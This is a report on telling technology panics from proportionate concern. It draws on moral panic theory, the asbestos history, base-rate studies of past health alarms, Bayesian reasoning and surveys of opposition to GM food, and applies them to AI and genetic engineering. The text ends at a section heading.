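# Telling Technology Panic from Proportionate Concern in AI and Genetic Engineering

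## What separates a technology panic from a proportionate concern

A technology panic is widespread alarm out of proportion to the evidence that a technology is harmful. A concern is proportionate when the worry and the response to it fit the probability, size and permanence of the harm and the drawbacks of acting. The two are often easy to tell apart in hindsight but harder to distinguish early, when a product is spreading fast and nobody has done the studies that would settle the question.

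In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She wrote that many of them took in these dramas much as an alcoholic drinks. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) recounts the case and notes that worry about children and radio has since almost disappeared.

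Early warnings about asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in textiles and insulation, proved justified. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that plainly endangered workers' health, and described the jagged, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a history of the mineral, that nobody refuted the early inspectors' reports and officials ignored them. Britain's first dust regulations came in 1931. A 1999 estimate projected about 250,000 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, in the European Union over 35 years. Historians still dispute how much officials could have known before the late 1920s.

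A reader going by credentials alone might well have trusted Preston, a physician with a large sample and a paper in a medical journal, over Deane, a lay inspector with a passage in an annual report.

### Moral panic and its five criteria

Sociologists used the term "moral panic" for disproportionate alarm before anyone applied it to technology. In 1972 Stanley Cohen published a study of the public reaction to seaside skirmishes between Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups of the early 1960s. In his definition, quoted by Garland (2008) in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades", and accredited experts pronounce their diagnoses and solutions. Then the condition fades from view, or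 it gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

The most widely used checklist comes from the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, describe a scare in which the fear exceeds the actual threat, and the first edition of their book, in 1994, gave five criteria for recognising one. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets them out:

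- Concern: worry rises to a level that shows in opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: people treat the group they blame as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a fair part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious, and that the group causes it.
- Disproportionality: concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up quickly and subsides quickly.

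Four of the five criteria describe the alarm itself, and researchers can check them using polls and newspaper archives. They do little to separate a panic from a sound warning. Asbestos was a real danger, yet it raised a similar alarm. Newspapers and broadcasters kept it high on the political agenda in Britain and the United States from 1964 to 1975, and the companies were easy to blame. The distinction therefore depends on the fifth criterion, disproportionality, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that the whole concept of moral panic rests on it.

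Scholars also dispute whether the concept of moral panic suits technologies at all. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that newer anxieties about the environment and biology differ from the classic panics because they are global, often start among ordinary people instead of officials, and have no definitive remedy. Sean Hier, another sociologist, replied that Ungar had exaggerated the contrast. Ungar's point does apply to new technologies in one respect. The Mods and Rockers had already done whatever damage they were going to do when newspapers wrote about them, whereas alarm about a new technology is mostly about damage still to come.

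### Why disproportion is hard to establish

A critic who calls an alarm disproportionate needs an estimate of the danger that is independent of the alarm. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, Waddington (1995) criticised Stuart Hall and colleagues on this point for describing British fear of street robbery in the early 1970s as a moral panic. Hall's group argued from official statistics that the crime problem had not become dramatically worse. Waddington replied that they had confused rates of change with increments of change, and that the evidence suggested the problem was getting worse. For example, if offences rise from 100 to 150 and then to 210 in successive years, the growth rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent while the yearly increase grows from 50 to 60, so one writer can report a slowing problem and another a worsening one. More broadly, Waddington objected that Hall and colleagues had no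 criterion of proportion, and so could not tell a panic from a sober appraisal.

In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) answers Waddington and two later critics, Cornwell and Linders, who had studied the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. Goode accuses them of contradicting themselves by saying that nobody can measure concern against threat while calling the fear of LSD a rational response to a real danger, which is itself a judgement of proportion. He proposes judging a reaction by comparing it with reactions to things at least as harmful. Alcohol also causes delusions, and drinking in pregnancy damages the fetus, yet alcohol provoked far less outrage than LSD in the 1960s.

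The reply works against anyone who makes both claims, but not against a critic who says only that the measurement is impossible. The comparison with alcohol can show that a society treated two dangers inconsistently, but it can't show whether the society feared LSD too much or alcohol too little. It also requires decent figures for both dangers, which seldom exist for a new technology.

Goode adds a list of clues for spotting a panic while it is under way: people pass on atrocity stories that turn out to be false, cite rare bad outcomes as typical, use words like "plague" and "scourge", and do not look for evidence. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the United States; a careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. These clues are useful, but they show how heated a reaction is, and reactions to real dangers can be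 heated too. In 1982 a British television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying at 47 of mesothelioma after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. Richard Doll, the epidemiologist whose own study had tied asbestos to lung cancer, criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. But the danger was real, and the government tightened its rules in response.

Garland separates factual questions from moral ones. Investigators can find more or less solid evidence on how common a behavior is, how much material damage it does and how large a risk is. But people will continue to disagree about how much moral weight a harm deserves, and a sociologist who calls a reaction a panic may simply not share the values behind it.

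Hazard and exposure are the basic tools for the part of the question that evidence can settle. A hazard is something that can cause harm, exposure is contact with it, and there is risk only when both are present. Asbestos in a sealed wall is as hazardous as asbestos in a carding room, but far fewer people breathe it. When government investigators examined 363 British asbestos workers for a 1930 report, they found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four years.

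Mistakes about exposure can therefore make an estimate badly wrong even where everybody agrees on the hazard. For decades researchers concentrated on asbestos factories and neglected the people who handled the finished product. When the American physician Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers and other users with at least 20 years of exposure, he found asbestosis in 339 of them, or 86 per cent. Mesothelioma was a further problem, because a few months of contact seemed to be enough to cause it and it took about 40 years to appear, so an investigator in 1930 could not have counted those cases. For a technology only now entering use, exposure has to be forecast, and any judgement about whether concern is proportionate is at least as uncertain as that forecast.

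### Orben's cycle of technology panics

Orben, a psychologist, proposes a four-stage cycle to explain why alarms of this kind keep returning. She defines technology panics as times when the general population worries intensely about a technology. The definition doesn't depend on whether the worry is justified, so a correct alarm could still count as a panic.

Orben calls the opening stage panic creation. A technology spreads quickly (Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940), and people link it to some social change that already troubles them. Technological determinism, the belief that technologies drive society and that society can do little to steer them, adds to the worry. Orben cites a survey in which 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

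Politicians gain from standing up for children against an industry, as Senator Estes Kefauver did over comic books in 1954. In the next stage, political outsourcing, they hand the search for answers to scientists. They may then use the answers selectively. For example, an American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

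In the stage of wheel reinvention, the scientists have no theory that carries over from one medium to the next, so they repeat their predecessors' questions. They ask first whether the new device harms all children, then which children it harms, then which content is harmful. The last stage is no progress and a new panic, in which research comes too slowly to guide policy and public attention moves on to a newer device.

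Orben based the cycle on fears about how novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media affected the young. In nearly all these cases, the feared harm was a gradual change in mood or behavior that had many other possible causes. A genetically modified crop reaches people as food, a pathogen can spread from a single release, and an AI system may act on its own in ways a radio cannot, so the cycle may not carry over to any of them. One part that plausibly does carry over is an idea Orben borrows from David Collingridge, who wrote on the control of technology. He argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that control is slow and expensive.

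In Orben's account of the cycle, earlier worries faded because people moved on to the next device, not because evidence calmed them. So the fact that an alarm faded is weak evidence that it was false.

### Two errors, and three questions

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses statistical terms for two mistakes in responding to a warning. A false positive is a case in which a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. A false negative is one in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action.

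| | People act on the warning | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is real | Warning heeded: less harm, at the cost of acting | Missed warning: the harm arrives in full (asbestos before 1931) |
| The harm is not real | False alarm, acted on: needless cost, lost benefits | False alarm, ignored: little lost |

Decision-makers can choose the column but do not know which row they are in. Even afterwards the rows can be hard to tell apart, because a heeded warning and a false alarm may both end with little or no harm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and observe that the problems were minor. If that was partly because programmers made repairs beforehand, the danger was partly real, and part of the episode belongs in the top row.

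The table covers whether the harm is real and what people did about it. Arguments over technology usually mix in the worried person's reasons as well. It helps to ask separately whether the feared harm is real, whether the person has good reasons to fear it, and whether the response is proportionate.

Whether a person turns out to be right about a danger does not show whether their reasons were good. Suppose a man in Rochdale, a mill town with a large asbestos works, had refused a job there in 1900 because he distrusted every new product. He would have spared his lungs, but the same rule would have led him to avoid bicycles and telephones. Philip Jenkins, by contrast, had good reason for a belief he later gave up. Garland recounts that Jenkins had spent a decade writing about exaggerated social menaces when he set out to debunk the scare over child pornography on the internet, so he had grounds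 to expect another inflated story. His own research persuaded him that the problem was substantial and neglected, and he wrote a book to raise the alarm.

A response can be too strong or too weak for the threat. Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that methamphetamine is harmful, but they doubt news reports of "instant addiction" and argue that alarm can exceed a real threat. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules were too weak. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. North American insurers had responded more proportionately. By 1918 they had seen enough disease to decline cover for asbestos workers.

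An explanation of why people are frightened, such as Cohen's or Orben's, cannot establish whether the danger is real. Cohen himself later said that showing people have exaggerated a problem does not prove there is no problem.

### Two technologies and five tests

Genetic engineering means deliberately changing an organism's DNA, either by moving genes from one species to another or by editing the genes already there. Its products include bacteria that make human insulin and crops that resist insects, and the same methods could alter human embryos or pathogens. Most current artificial intelligence systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best known are language models, which learn by predicting text and can then answer questions and write software. When connected to other programs, they can also act as "agents" that carry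 out tasks with many steps.

Five tests help in judging a warning about AI or genetic engineering while the evidence is incomplete. Scholars writing on risk, psychology and regulation proposed the underlying criteria separately; the selection and order are original to this report.

1. The record of similar alarms supplies a base rate, meaning how often comparable warnings proved right before one looks at the details of the new case.
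2. Opposition that responds to facts deserves more weight than opposition that would stay the same whatever the studies found.
3. The source of the warning matters, because people differ in what they know about a technology and in what they stand to gain or lose by raising the alarm.
4. The route to harm is the chain of steps from the technology to the feared outcome, and a sound warning has evidence for each step.
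5. Severity and permanence have to be weighed against the cost of acting, since a harm that nobody could undo may justify protection before proof, as the precautionary principle holds.

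## How often past alarms about technology were right

Estimating how often alarms about technology prove right requires a list of past alarms not chosen by outcome, and enough hindsight to judge each one. Two studies come close enough to be useful. Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) re-examined 31 old health controversies. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, checked 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. The results seem at first to conflict. Mazur judged 13 of his 31 warnings mistaken, while Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of their 88 cases as false alarms.

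### Mazur's 31 controversies

Mazur took the 31 cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on technologies that had shocked the public. Lawless had identified them as public controversies between 1948 and 1971. They included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Mazur deliberately chose old cases because science had advanced since 1977 and many of the verdicts had changed. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken.

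He then asked whether the valid warnings had looked different from the start. In his review of *True Warnings and False Alarms* in *Resources*, the magazine of an American research institute, J. W. Anderson reports what Mazur found:

- Source: warnings that came out of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than warnings from a government agent or a citizens' advocacy group.
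- Isolation: warnings proved true more often when no other health scares were in the news.
- Hype: warnings that sources or journalists worked unusually hard to publicise were no more and no less likely to be valid than the rest.

The result on hype is relevant to Goode's clues for spotting a panic, such as atrocity stories and words like "plague". If true and false warnings are hyped equally often, the tone of the coverage doesn't help readers judge the danger. A plausible reason for the result on isolation is that editors already running health stories will accept weaker ones, but 31 cases are too few to test that.

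The warning about DDT does not fit the pattern well. Anderson calls it arguably the most important case in the political growth of the modern environmental movement. Rachel Carson, who raised it in *Silent Spring*, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, outside any research institution. Her readers also remembered other recent scares, including a false one over cranberries treated with a herbicide and a true one over the drug thalidomide. A reader who applied Mazur's clues on publication day would have trusted Carson's book less, both because of its source and because it did not stand apart from other scares. Yet Hansen and Tickner list DDT among the real risks.

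If the 31 cases were a random draw from all health alarms, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent, rather than exactly 58. But the sample was not random. Lawless collected controversies, so a warning had to become news to get onto his list. That would have excluded Lucy Deane's 1898 remarks on asbestos, which officials ignored, as well as any scare that died within a week. Leaving out ignored warnings makes the rate look too low, leaving out short-lived scares makes it look too high, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

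Hindsight may also have influenced Mazur's coding, because he sorted the warnings into true and false in one chapter and coded their early features in the next.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, in 2001, contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and his colleagues therefore searched the writings of people who complain of over-regulation and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) contains the first version of the results.

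They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. First, an authority suspected a risk and imposed measures against it, such as a ban, restriction or label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and used journal articles only where no such reviews existed.

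The entries in their list add up as follows.

| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Evidence uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Both hazard and exposure exist | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted on the warning | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
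| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one danger would create another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Regulated, and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

The four false positives were alarms about saccharin, food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu and Southern corn leaf blight, a corn disease. Only the first two concerned a technology in the usual sense.

All four warnings rested on some evidence. In 1976 a new flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19 infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. Two small studies had already suggested that the virus was mild; in the British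 one, researchers injected six volunteers and four developed minor symptoms. But several theories about flu cycles predicted an epidemic, and a new strain had never appeared without one. Scientists found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and only later learned that the mechanism seems not to operate in people.

The four cases also show the harm a false alarm can do. The federal government spent over $100 million on the flu programme and paid a further $83 million in compensation. By mid-December 1976, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal.

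Three entries on the list involve genetic engineering: genetically modified organisms in general, the effect of insect-resistant corn on monarch butterflies, and bovine somatotropin, a growth hormone that modified bacteria produce and farmers give to dairy cows. Hansen and Tickner classify all three as "the jury is still out", meaning that they lacked high confidence in safety when they reviewed the literature, not that they found harm.

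All 88 cases came from people who alleged an overreaction, so the list ought to contain many false alarms. Yet the risk was real in 28 of them, which is a poor record for the critics. For example, they had counted concern about damage to the ozone layer as an overreaction, but Mazur cites that damage as a hazard on which scientists broadly agree.

The sample cannot support the paper's broader claim that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", because the researchers did not search for false negatives in the same way as false positives. The sample also cannot show how often alarms in general were right, because it leaves out undisputed warnings.

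The definition also leaves out much of what critics complain about. They object to heavy regulation of minor risks as well as imaginary ones, but Hansen and Tickner count only the imaginary ones because they consider it highly subjective whether a rule is excessive for a real risk. The critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests and crops. A federal assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that some sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests were. This shows that the risk was real, but not that the alarm was proportionate.

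### Why the counts do not conflict

Much of the gap between 13 false alarms in 31 and four in 88 comes from what each study counted. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Later, large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its interpretation. This was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it did harm because vaccination rates in Britain fell. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and no government restricted it, so the episode does not meet the condition that an authority must have acted.

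The two studies also set different standards of proof. Mazur had to call each warning true or false, while Hansen and Tickner could leave a case undecided, and did so for 32 of the 88. Their undecided cases include electromagnetic fields and the cranberry scare. Mazur treats the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia as unsupported by research, and Anderson calls the cranberry scare false. Hansen and Tickner point out that safety is hard to prove to a strict standard. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

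The lists can be roughly compared by leaving out the 32 undecided cases and the 13 in the categories for narrow definitions and trade-offs, and counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false. That leaves 28 real risks and 15 false alarms, so 65 per cent of the remaining warnings were right, close to Mazur's 58 per cent. The match may be partly luck. Counting every unregulated alarm as false favours the critics, because one of those alarms was about asbestos in hair dryers, and asbestos is hazardous. The samples also overlap, as Hansen and Tickner took seven cases from Mazur's book and one from Lawless's.

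### Combining the record with a clue

A base rate is a starting point, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to adjust it for evidence about the case at hand. In its simplest form the rule works with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (how common the clue is among true warnings ÷ how common it is among false ones)

Based on Mazur's record, the starting odds that a warning is right are 18 to 13, or about 58 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some early clue, such as publication by a recognised research institution, is twice as common among true warnings as among false ones. The odds for a warning with that clue would then be 36 to 13, or about 73 per cent.

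In whole numbers, suppose there are 310 warnings in Mazur's proportions, 180 true and 130 false, and the clue appears in 60 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. The clue then appears in 108 true warnings and 39 false ones, so 108 of the 147 warnings with the clue are true, again about 73 per cent. Of the 163 warnings without the clue, 72 are true, or 44 per cent, so a warning that lacks the clue is still worth considering.

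Two clues of this strength would raise the figure to about 85 per cent if they were independent, but Mazur's may not be. If campaigners tend to issue warnings when the news is already full of scares, their warnings will often fail on both source and isolation, and a reader who counts both failures in full will trust those warnings too little.

The starting figure matters more than any single clue of this size. Someone who believes that only one alarm in 20 is right, and finds the same clue, should raise their estimate from 5 per cent to just under 10 per cent. Most disagreement over whether to take a new alarm seriously is therefore about how often past alarms were right.

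### The argument that past panics were foolish

Many people who are relaxed about AI point to the record of past alarms. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic". His examples include electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet, and he credits the Pessimists Archive with documenting the pattern. The archive collects old newspaper clippings with alarming stories about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, and about AI from the 1950s onward. A guest essayist in the Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, found all of these stories amusing in hindsight.

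Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro make a more elaborate version of the case in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They describe a four-stage cycle. At first, few people know the technology and fears stay low. Activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists then spread alarm until it peaks. In the third stage, the public gets used to the technology and fears subside. Finally, the alarmists move on to something newer.

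Grady and Castro draw their examples from printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers blamed dime novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro place generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music, in the stage of rising panic, and they urge legislators to pause new rules aimed at it.

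The examples are real and show that worries about new entertainment media have often been silly, but they were all chosen after the fears had faded, and all three are creative media. Choosing asbestos, thalidomide and lead paint in the same way would suggest that early warnings are always ignored and always right. The Pessimists Archive is also a poor source of base rates, because it collects alarms that look foolish today without counting those that don't. Andreessen's own list includes technologies that proved dangerous. Electric wires strung over New York's streets killed several people in the early years of electric light, and cars have killed far more.

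Some of the concerns in Grady and Castro's history had merit. Musicians feared that records would take away their living, and in 1942 the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from recording. The union lifted the ban in return for royalties, so some of the worry was about money. The composer John Philip Sousa complained in 1906 that manufacturers could copy his work a thousand times over, and Grady and Castro accept that this was a legitimate issue.

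Andreessen concedes in the same essay that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He argues that a moral panic is irrational and inflates what may be a legitimate concern into hysteria. So the dispute is again about whether the concern is out of proportion to the danger, and old newspaper clippings provide no independent estimate of that danger.

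Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticises the crude form of the argument from past false alarms in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", on his site Astral Codex Ten. He responds to an online thread that said people once feared coffee, now known to be safe, and concluded that AI would be safe too. He summarises the logic as "I can think of one thing that didn't happen, therefore nothing happens", then tries to find a better version of the argument.

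People who cite a false alarm, such as the one over coffee, to dismiss a new one may be making any of several arguments. They may mean that most technologies do not go wrong, but people use the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They may mean that prophecies of doom have a terrible record, to which Alexander answers that many predictions of mass death came true, naming the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. The coffee story might also be meant to show only that an alarm can be wrong, but nobody had denied that. Or it may remind listeners of a rule of thumb they already hold, such as "scares blow over", in which case the argument depends on whether that rule is sound.

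One story about a false coffee scare is weak evidence of how often alarms are wrong. Mazur's list alone contains 13 false alarms, so anyone could find a dozen such stories even if most alarms were right. Hansen and Tickner also include a coffee scare, over pancreatic cancer, among the unregulated alarms.

Some readers who replied on Astral Codex Ten defended the argument as a rule of thumb. One proposed that most threats promoted by people who stand to gain from them never materialize, which is a claim about sources and motives more than about technology. Another noted that nobody had predicted Alexander's examples of mass death far in advance. A third thought the argument worked against high-status people who know little about the subject, but not against Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, leading AI researchers who have warned about their own field. This reader suggested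 that they more closely resemble the Manhattan Project scientists who worried about the atomic bomb.

Several readers also pointed out that people can remember heeded warnings as false alarms, which makes the record of past warnings look worse than it was. Climate change deniers, for example, cite the ozone layer as a scare that came to nothing, though the harm was limited because governments acted.

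Repeated warnings about the same technology need to be considered separately, because critics often point out that earlier predictions of trouble with AI failed. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try a new drug at 100 mg. The doctor advises against it, the patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then warns against any higher dose. If the drug becomes dangerous at some unknown dose, a careful doctor who warns against each increase will be wrong until the patient reaches that dose.

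Critics are right that failed warnings are evidence against a danger, but the next step can still be riskier than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug is tested at ten doses, rising in equal steps from 100 to 1,000 mg. There is a 50 per cent chance that it is harmless at every dose. Otherwise, it turns deadly at one of the ten, each equally likely. The risk of the first dose is 5 per cent. After eight safe doses, the chance that the drug is dangerous at all has fallen from 50 to 17 per cent. But the remaining danger now lies in only two doses, so the risk of the ninth is about 8 per cent. The same pattern could hold for successive AI models if growing capability is what makes them dangerous.

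### Choosing the reference class

Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that someone judged similar enough to count. Any new case belongs to many classes, each with its own rate, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right one. This is called the reference class problem. For example, corn that makes its own insecticide can be classed with new crop varieties, with insecticides such as DDT, or with foods that have caused scares, such as cranberries.

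AI can be compared with an even wider range of past cases. Grady and Castro compare it with books, records and films, and get a rate of justified alarm close to zero. Comparing it with Mazur's health controversies gives 58 per cent. For jobs, the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023) compares the shifts that AI may bring with the movement of workers out of agriculture in the early twentieth century and out of manufacturing in recent decades. Those changes were large and painful, but employment did not collapse.

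A narrow class of past cases resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples, so its rate is less reliable. A writer may also pick the class to fit a conclusion already reached. It helps to name the class before counting, to explain what its members have in common in how they could cause harm, and to try more than one class. If the classes give similar rates, the choice between them matters little. If the rates range from near zero to 58 per cent, as they do for AI, the record cannot settle the question, and the judgment has to depend more on the details of the case.

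The risk of human extinction is harder to judge from past cases. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the strongest form of the argument that almost nothing ever kills humanity, so anyone who predicts that something will must first bring strong evidence. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and no past case resembles it, yet few people would conclude that it was safe.

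Another reason to distrust the low rate is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no surviving record could include one. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent a century, people would still be alive after five centuries in about 95 per cent of worlds, compared with about 3 per cent if the risk were 50 per cent. Survivors in either case would find no extinction in their records. Philosophers dispute whether survival is itself some evidence of low risk, but survivors cannot calculate the rate of extinction from the record the way Mazur could with health scares.

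The gap in the record covers only disasters with no survivors. Smaller disasters and near misses do leave evidence, and a technology that could kill everyone might well cause some of those first. Most warnings about modified crops, and many about AI, concern harms that survivors could record, so the record of past alarms is as usable for judging them as it was for saccharin or DDT.

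## Opposition that does not depend on the facts

The record of past alarms is too mixed to settle whether AI or genetic engineering is dangerous, so it helps to ask what would change the minds of people who object. Some would drop their objection if good studies showed the technology to be safe, while others would keep it whatever the studies found.

If someone would oppose a product whether or not it did harm, their opposition is equally likely whether a warning about the product is true or false. Under Bayes' rule, it therefore does not change the odds that the warning is true. A warning that had a 58 per cent chance of being true before they objected still has a 58 per cent chance afterwards.

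Fixed opposition does not make a danger imaginary either, so somebody still has to check the reasons that opponents give.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and probability neglect

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, studied why the public fears some hazards far more than specialists do. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he reported how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd. Unlike the League members' rankings, the experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths.

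To find out what else people were responding to, Slovic and his colleagues had them rate hazards on a long list of features, then grouped the features whose ratings rose and fell together. One group, dread, combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Another, unfamiliarity, combined newness, unobservable effects, delayed harm and risks that science does not yet understand. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity had a weaker influence. DNA technology scored as one of the least familiar hazards.

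Some of these features are good reasons for concern. Asbestos disease appears decades after exposure, and the workers who breathed the dust were not the people who profited from it. But a person can also dread something without any evidence that the harm is likely. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues showed that feelings can shape estimates of risk directly, an effect they called the affect heuristic. People who learned that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

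The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related error called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid the risk of a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and $10 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was the loss of $20, the answers were $1 and $18.

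Someone who fears a technology in this way may take little notice of a study showing that the danger is a hundred times less likely than they thought. That is a mistake by their own standards, because they object to the technology for the harm it might do. Their position differs from that of someone who thinks the technology is wrong even if it does no harm.

### Opponents of genetically modified food

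The best-known studies of fixed opposition concern genetically modified (GM) food. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans chosen to match the population on age, gender and income. The 859 participants who passed attention checks said whether they opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether governments should ban it however large the benefits and however small the risks.

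Of the 803 people who remained after 56 were excluded for contradictory answers, 515 (64 per cent) were opposed. Of those, 366 (71 per cent) wanted a ban regardless of the risks and benefits. Scott et al. call them moral absolutists. In later work, the same researchers use the term "consequence-insensitive".

The participants also read short scenes, such as one in which a woman eats tomatoes that scientists have modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Scott et al. concluded that many opponents would not respond to arguments about risks and benefits.

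Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, rejected that conclusion. They pointed out that the people who wanted a ban also believed that GM food was harmful, so answering the survey meant setting aside their own reason for objecting. They compared this to child prostitution, which almost anyone would say should remain illegal however great its benefits, even though they object to it because it harms children. Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey and found that absolutists' support for legal restrictions depended heavily on how risky they thought GM food was. This link was stronger among absolutists than among other opponents, and Gray and Schein calculated that perceived risk explained over 30 times as much as disgust did.

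Scott and her co-authors replied that by an absolutist they meant someone who refuses to trade a value against other goods, and that such a person may well see harm too. They also corrected Gray and Schein's calculation. Disgust and perceived risk overlap, and Gray and Schein's method attributed nearly all of the overlap to risk. With a method that divides the overlap between them, risk explained 30 per cent of the variation in support for restrictions and disgust 8 per cent. The direction of cause remains open, because people who already dislike GM food may come to believe that it is dangerous. Other psychologists later disputed the role of disgust altogether, arguing that the questionnaire did not properly measure a disposition to disgust and that people mainly feel worry and suspicion about GM food.

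A better way to learn whether opponents would change their minds is to give them reasons to. Scott et al. tried this in a pilot study with 355 people recruited online. Some rated ten arguments in favour of GM food before answering the questions about a ban, and the rest answered first. Absolutists made up 35 per cent of those who had not yet seen the arguments and 29 per cent of those who had, a difference that chance could easily produce. But with only about 170 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 16 points, so the pilot cannot rule out that arguments change a fair number of minds. Opponents also rated even the strongest arguments as unpersuasive, and people have no reason to change their answers because of claims they don't believe.

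Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found similar views on a ban in larger samples from three countries. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a survey of 1,599 people, 81 per cent of opponents in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France would ban such food whatever the risks and benefits. These opponents were also less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it. But in a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the same researchers reported that opposition responded specifically to moral counterarguments. If that holds up, some people whom no safety study would persuade might listen to an argument about what is natural.

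### What strong opponents know

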